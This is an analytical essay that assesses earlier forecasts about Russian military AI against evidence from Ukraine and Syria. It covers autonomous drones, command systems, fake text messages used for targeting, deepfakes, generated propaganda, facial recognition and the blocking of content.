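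Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Russian drones, told the newspaper that the strike was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also cites experts who believe that Russia had not previously killed anyone without a human in the loop. Bondar's report says that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", though casualties can include the wounded.

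This was probably not the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone in this war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that, about two years earlier, ten small drones had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and had killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, the Ukrainian test gave the drones much more freedom than the Russian operators gave theirs in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has also been testing AI that selects targets over Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

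### What became of the grand control system

Russia's automated command network has done worse than its drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, describes a plan from the early 2000s to link sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level of the armed forces. The ministry wrote detailed standards for the network and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, to run it, but the complete network never reached front-line units.

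CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry relies on state institutes that build missiles and jammers well but are poor at software. They still collect users' requirements largely on paper questionnaires, and programmers often start work without knowing everything the system has to do.

The clearest failure was the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, which was supposed to give units a shared live picture of the battlefield. The army reportedly used it in a large exercise in 2016, and it went into production by 2018. Konaev and Bendett wrote about command systems a year later but didn't mention it. Reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to jamming. Secure communications, the condition Konaev and Bendett had attached to their forecast, were therefore already a known weak point.

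Industry's plans for centrally controlled drones were no more successful. In 2021, Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones, presented the Grom, an unmanned aircraft meant to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and CSIS found no evidence that the swarm had ever flown in combat. By August 2025, industry observers expected Kronshtadt to go bankrupt.

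Russian soldiers made do with civilian apps, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map program for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In 2024, the Russian government banned Discord, which disrupted the units that relied on it. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware circulated among the troops and collected their locations and files.

### Smaller tools that worked

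The war also changed what commanders needed from software. A deputy head of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces has said that drones, which rarely attacked anything in Syria, now carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. So the ministry turned from the all-encompassing network to narrower programs that manage drones and connect them with guns.

The most successful of these is Glaz/Groza. Unknown developers created it in 2023, and it was fairly widespread by August 2025. Glaz, which means "eye", is unrelated to the parachute camera of the same name that Konaev and Bendett described. A drone pilot centres a target on the screen and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's position data and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shot, the pilot marks where it landed, and Groza corrects the aim. According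 to CSIS, this cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

None of these steps needs AI. Groza uses the army's ordinary firing tables, and a person finds the target. The program speeds up artillery correction, which Russian drones were already doing in Syria. It may have affected the war more than any AI command system so far. Newer versions also let units reserve radio frequencies, because Russian jammers had regularly disabled Russian drones.

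In August 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, another attempt at a shared battlefield picture, with field trials to begin that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was a new system or a reworked version of the failed one. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which was already using its Delta system in the field. According to Легалов and Барышников's *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (2026), US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told a Senate committee in May 2026 that Delta joined every drone, sensor and strike system in one network. Delta, as he described it, is close to the system that Konaev and Bendett thought Russia might build.

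Russian military AI is also more advanced at recognizing images and signals than at analyzing text. On a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (technology proven in use), Russian specialists rate their image and signal recognition at 6 to 9 and their text analysis at 1 to 3. When planning and running operations, officers spend over 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents, but the Russian forces have no certified AI for this work. They also want AI that would forecast losses and the speed of an advance and suggest options to commanders, who would still make the decisions.

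The gap may widen. In 2025 the ministry began building a database of drone video and strike results, with each pilot's footage tied to a personal number to prevent faked scores. The footage is also training material for image recognition. Much of the public information about the database comes from a ministry video of Belousov's visit to a command post, and that video was probably made partly for propaganda.

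### Russia's place in military AI

Russia's national strategy names the United States and China as leaders in AI and concentrates on applying what others have developed. Russia is not trying to compete with either country in frontier AI, the most capable general models. Russian developers adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. CSIS states in its summary that they do this for military use, but its detailed evidence on language models is mostly about civilian companies and their job advertisements, from which it infers what the army will probably do. The evidence is stronger for image recognition, because Ukraine has recovered drones that use it.

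Russia's strategy sets a modest computing goal of raising national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. About a thousand of the data-centre chips Nvidia introduced in 2022 can reach that speed at the low precision AI normally uses, and leading American companies have far more than that. A drone needs very little of this capacity, because a small onboard computer can run a trained recognition network.

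Those small computers are largely American. CSIS searched a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from Russian weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI. U.S. companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it overstates how many did.

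China matters more as a transit route than as a manufacturer. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and cannot trace modules that resellers pass on. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile with markings that dated it to March 2025, three years into the wartime export restrictions.

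Russia has done better against Ukraine than many expected. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones. According to Gwara Media (2026), he reasoned that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets earlier and has its own prototypes, but that Russia put AI on its cheapest drone and spread it along the whole front, while Ukraine has no equally cheap drone to put it on. Beskrestnov had already predicted in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia would also put AI on the Shahed, its long-range attack drone.

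Before 2022, Western sceptics focused mainly on Russia's budgets, its research and its dependence on imports. They were right about these weaknesses, but a $300 airframe with a computer costing a few hundred dollars depends only on the imports, which kept coming. The 2021 Chatham House study that questioned whether Russia could keep up had also advised NATO to judge Russian AI by its place in Russia's way of war, including attacks on an enemy's command and communications.

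Beskrestnov compared how quickly each side has spread the technology. Neither side has published how many of its drones select their own targets. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

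## Phone messages, deepfakes and generated propaganda

The second half of Konaev and Bendett's article covers information operations, including an example from the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. Soldiers' families received a text saying "Your son is killed in action" and called or texted the soldiers to check. The soldiers then got a text urging them to "retreat and live". Shortly afterwards, artillery hit the place where Russian-backed separatists had detected a jump in phone use.

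The false death notice got the soldiers to use their phones. A phone in use gives off a radio signal, and receivers in two or more places can locate the phone by comparing the directions the signal comes from, without decoding the call. Several dozen phones transmitting together in a wood or a half-empty village probably belong to a military unit, so their location is enough for an artillery crew to target them.

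The story comes from Liam Collins, a US Army colonel who described it in ARMY magazine in the summer of 2018. Business Insider's *Russian-backed separatists are using terrifying text messages to shock adversaries* and Task & Purpose both quote his passage. Collins starts one step earlier, with a text telling the soldiers that they are "surrounded and abandoned". He presents the sequence as a tactic and gives no place, date or unit. Konaev and Bendett write that it happened "in at least one instance", which suggests a documented attack. Collins had spent a lot of time in Ukraine and may have heard about it from soldiers, but the complete sequence depends on his account.

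There is better evidence for the separate steps. Four American researchers interviewed Ukrainian officials and soldiers in the summer of 2017 for the Army Cyber Institute's *Defending the Borderland*. They reported that soldiers and their families had received targeted texts. Several groups also told them that Russian forces located clusters of signals and directed fire at those clusters. There were signs that the attackers copied contact lists from hacked phones, which would explain how they got the families' numbers. Ukrainian soldiers depended on their own phones partly because they had about one radio for every 350 people.

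### Leer-3 and the fake phone masts

In 2017, the Associated Press documented nearly four dozen texts to Ukrainian soldiers, the earliest from 2014. One, received near the front at Avdiivka, warned that "they'll find your bodies when the snow melts". The agency concluded that the texts almost certainly came from cell site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to the simulator as if it were their own network, and its operator can then send them messages that appear to come from someone else. At Debaltseve in February 2015, some texts appeared to come from fellow soldiers and said that the commander had deserted.

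Konaev and Bendett describe Leer-3, a Russian system that carries such a simulator on a drone, and say it can send text, images and video to up to 6,000 phones at a time. A Russian military magazine cited by the Associated Press gave a lower figure of 2,000 phones in an area 6 km wide, and a 2022 Russian statement quoted by Army Recognition also gave about 2,000. Leer-3 normally uses three drones, so 6,000 may be the total for all three.

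The article says only that Russia "may have used" Leer-3 in Ukraine. Stronger evidence came in March 2020, when an international monitoring mission's drone spotted one on the edge of Luhansk. But Leer-3 was first sighted in the region in the spring and summer of 2015, so other equipment probably sent the Debaltseve texts. The Army Cyber Institute names a different Russian system, the Lorandit, as the main one for intercepting phones.

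None of this needed AI. It took a fake mast, stolen contact lists, direction-finding and ordinary artillery.

Konaev and Bendett suggest that a fleet of such drones over a city would be a powerful tool for information operations. It would reach more people there, but finding targets would be harder. According to the Russian statement, Leer-3's main task is to detect groups of phones in forests, along riverbeds and in village sheds, where there are few civilians. A group of phones in an apartment block may belong only to residents.

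Soldiers mostly played down the texts. Roman Chashurin, a tank gunner at Debaltseve, told the Associated Press that his unit joked about them, and a serviceman quoted by UNIAN said that nobody had left his position. Soldiers have reasons to play down such messages, and a volunteer who often visited the front thought that they did affect some exhausted people. The Army Cyber Institute also heard of demoralisation, but judged that electronic, cyber and information attacks together had not measurably changed the fighting between the two armies, though they had probably let Russia hold its ground with fewer soldiers. Ukrainian troops left Debaltseve only after three weeks of bombardment, which *In Ukraine, Russia Weaponizes Fake News to Fight a Real War* (Peterson, 2017) describes using a Ukrainian officer's diary.

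### Aleppo and the "information work"

Konaev and Bendett argue that operations against the enemy's public at home are especially important in urban warfare, because battles for cities are long and deadly, and a public that turns against the war can end it. They count the text-message attack among these operations because it targeted soldiers' families. It is an awkward example, since the families were only a means of reaching soldiers at the front.

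Konaev and Bendett's main example of information operations in the conflict zone is the Russian claim that "information work" won neighbourhoods in Aleppo without a fight. They don't endorse the claim, but they also don't mention the siege of the city.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2017) found that pro-government forces encircled eastern Aleppo in late July 2016 to force its surrender, trapping civilians without adequate food. The investigators drew on 291 interviews, satellite images and medical records. They documented daily Syrian and Russian air strikes over several months, according to UN Geneva's *Aleppo aerial campaign deliberately targeted hospitals and humanitarian convoy* (2017). Kozak (2016), in *Russian Airstrikes in Syria*, reported that Russia stepped up its bombing in the last two days before the surrender deal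 of 13 December.

Russian officers gave a different account at the time. In TASS's *General Staff* (9 December 2016), Lieutenant-General Sergei Rudskoi said that government forces had recaptured 52 neighbourhoods "after a successful offensive" and that more than 1,000 fighters had left voluntarily. Both could be true, but leaflets and loudspeakers were evidently not the reason most of those neighbourhoods changed hands.

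Russia's figure of 130,000 departing civilians is doubtful too. At one point in the offensive, Russia's Defence Ministry said 80,000 had left that week, while its ally, the Syrian government, estimated 20,000, according to Morning Star's *Syria*. The UN investigators found that the evacuation agreement, under which many left at the end, gave residents no option to stay and amounted to the war crime of forced displacement, according to DW's *UN Syria probe describes war crimes in Aleppo* (2017). Syrian forces also took hundreds of men and boys from their families and conscripted them.

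The same inquiry supports Russia's claim that some armed groups kept civilians from fleeing and used them as human shields. Accurate information about safe routes could have saved lives there, and may have led some people to leave. However, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the opposition called most of the advertised routes "death traps" and denied news reports that people were using them. Daniel and Presl (2021), in *Russian Civilian Outreach and Information Operations in Syria*, conclude that Russia relied more on force and partnership with the elite in Syria than on winning over the public. Aleppo is therefore weak evidence that Russian persuasion is effective, with or without AI.

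### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic forgery of a person's face or voice made with machine learning. Konaev and Bendett based their forecast on *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Samsung's AI laboratory in Moscow published two months before their article. The program it describes learns how faces move in general from a large collection of videos. It can then animate a new person from a single photo, using someone else's facial movements as a guide.

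The Samsung method needs lengthy training on many videos, as earlier methods did, although the article says it doesn't. The developers do this training once, in advance. The article's practical conclusion still holds, because an attacker with the trained model needs only one or a few photos of each new victim.

Konaev and Bendett imagined a fake video of American troops committing atrocities that sets off unrest in an occupied city. They argued that debunking it might come too late because false news spreads "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than true news. They were quoting *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared more than 4.5 million times on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had judged whether the stories were true. False stories were 70 percent more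 likely to be retweeted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

The study fits the scenario less well than it seems. It measured sharing, not belief, and covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the result, so people were responsible for the difference. This somewhat undercuts the article's worry about "disinformation at machine speed", though machines could still supply people with more false stories to share.

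The first prominent wartime test of a deepfake came on 16 March 2022, when hackers broke into a Ukrainian television broadcast and aired a fake video of President Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the video was extremely poor and had little effect. The video's impact was also limited because the Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky answered the same day with a real one.

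The failure of the Zelensky video is little evidence that a fake atrocity video would also fail, because an atrocity video would be harder to refute. A president can appear on camera and deny having surrendered, but a platoon accused of killing civilians has to prove that something never happened, perhaps on a street that investigators can't reach.

### Text at scale, and whether it persuades

In 2019, Russian influence campaigns created fake accounts by hand. Konaev and Bendett correctly expected AI to automate the accounts and their posts, and to vary the wording enough to slip past filters. Although the Russian military's text-analysis software is weak, propagandists could use commercial models made elsewhere. According to Frontliner, the Doppelgänger campaign used generative AI to fill copies of the websites of Bild, The Guardian and other outlets. Russia's security service, the FSB,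 directed a separate operation that ran about 1,000 accounts on X with AI-made profiles imitating Americans.

Check First and Reset Tech, two groups that track disinformation, counted 230 separate items from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload in the year to June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. Most of the 587 were made with AI tools, and they included videos with cloned voices. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it began rewriting articles with a language model. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old.

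In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested 8,221 Americans. About 24 percent of those who had read nothing about a set of propaganda claims agreed with them. Agreement rose to 47 percent among people who first read real articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and to 44 percent among those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Current models write far better than GPT-3. But the experimenters gave people the text and asked for their opinions straight afterwards, and a propagandist can't control whether people read the text or when their opinions matter.

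Outside experiments, influence campaigns reach few of the people they want to persuade. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys from the 2016 election campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had just shut down five influence operations, two of them Russian, and that none had gained a much larger audience by using its models. OpenAI has an interest in reporting this, but its finding is consistent with the independent research.

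These results may not carry over to a war zone, where people have fewer sources to choose from. The separatist authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk blocked Ukrainian and foreign news sites, and in 2017 some villages on the Ukrainian side could receive only Russian television over the air. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared Ukrainian districts with and without Russian television signals and found that Russian television raised the pro-Russian vote in 2014. It persuaded people who already leaned that way and tended to repel those who didn't. This is evidence that ordinary television can influence elections, but none of these studies measured the effect of generated propaganda on soldiers or residents during a battle for a city, which the article's forecast depends on.

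### Faces

The third forecast was that face recognition like NtechLab's, applied to video from drones and robots, would help Russian troops in a city. Russia did use the technology on its own population. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case about policing with fixed cameras in a city at peace, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom they had apparently identified and tracked down with face recognition.

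Russian forces have also collected biometric data in occupied areas. Human Rights Watch (2022), in *"We Had No Choice"*, described the "filtration" of people fleeing Mariupol, in which officials took their fingerprints, photographed their faces from the front and side, and searched their phones. Software could use a database of such photographs to recognize known people at a checkpoint, though the collection of photographs alone doesn't show that anyone used them that way.

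The best-documented military use was Ukrainian. In April 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches with the American facial recognition program Clearview AI, many of them on dead Russian soldiers. Volunteers then used the matches to tell 582 Russian families that their relatives had died, sometimes sending pictures of the bodies. This closely resembled the text-message attack that Konaev and Bendett described, except that it used AI and the messages were true rather than false.

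### Is blocking only damage control?

Konaev and Bendett regard filtering out malicious content and blocking bots as, "at best, damage control measures". They argue that lies spread quickly and have often done irreversible harm to an army's legitimacy in a city by the time someone removes them. This is a fair objection to deleting individual posts, and generated text makes it stronger because a new version takes almost no effort to produce.

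It is less convincing against blocking a whole channel. In March 2017, Peterson noted that Ukraine still hadn't blocked Russian websites. Ukraine banned the main Russian social networks that May, and weeks later the Army Cyber Institute called the limits on Russian influence remarkably successful and likely to help morale at the front. It was much too early to know that, but Golovchenko (2022) found that activity on the banned network VKontakte fell even among pro-Russian users, who could have got around the ban. A ban also restricts what a country's own citizens can read, which Ukrainian academics defended to the American team as normal for a country at war.

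The Zelensky video also shows the value of warning people before a forgery appears, which does not require deleting or blocking anything. According to the Army Cyber Institute, volunteer fact-checkers such as StopFake likewise limited the effect of Russian stories because Ukrainians trusted the fact-checkers.

The obvious defence against the death-notice texts was to stop using mobile phones. Some Ukrainian units around Mariupol went back to signal flags and wired telephones. Elsewhere, commanders banned phones in the battle zone, but soldiers who wanted to reach their relatives often ignored the ban. When the American researchers asked soldiers whether they worried about using unprotected phones, the soldiers usually answered, "we still have to live".
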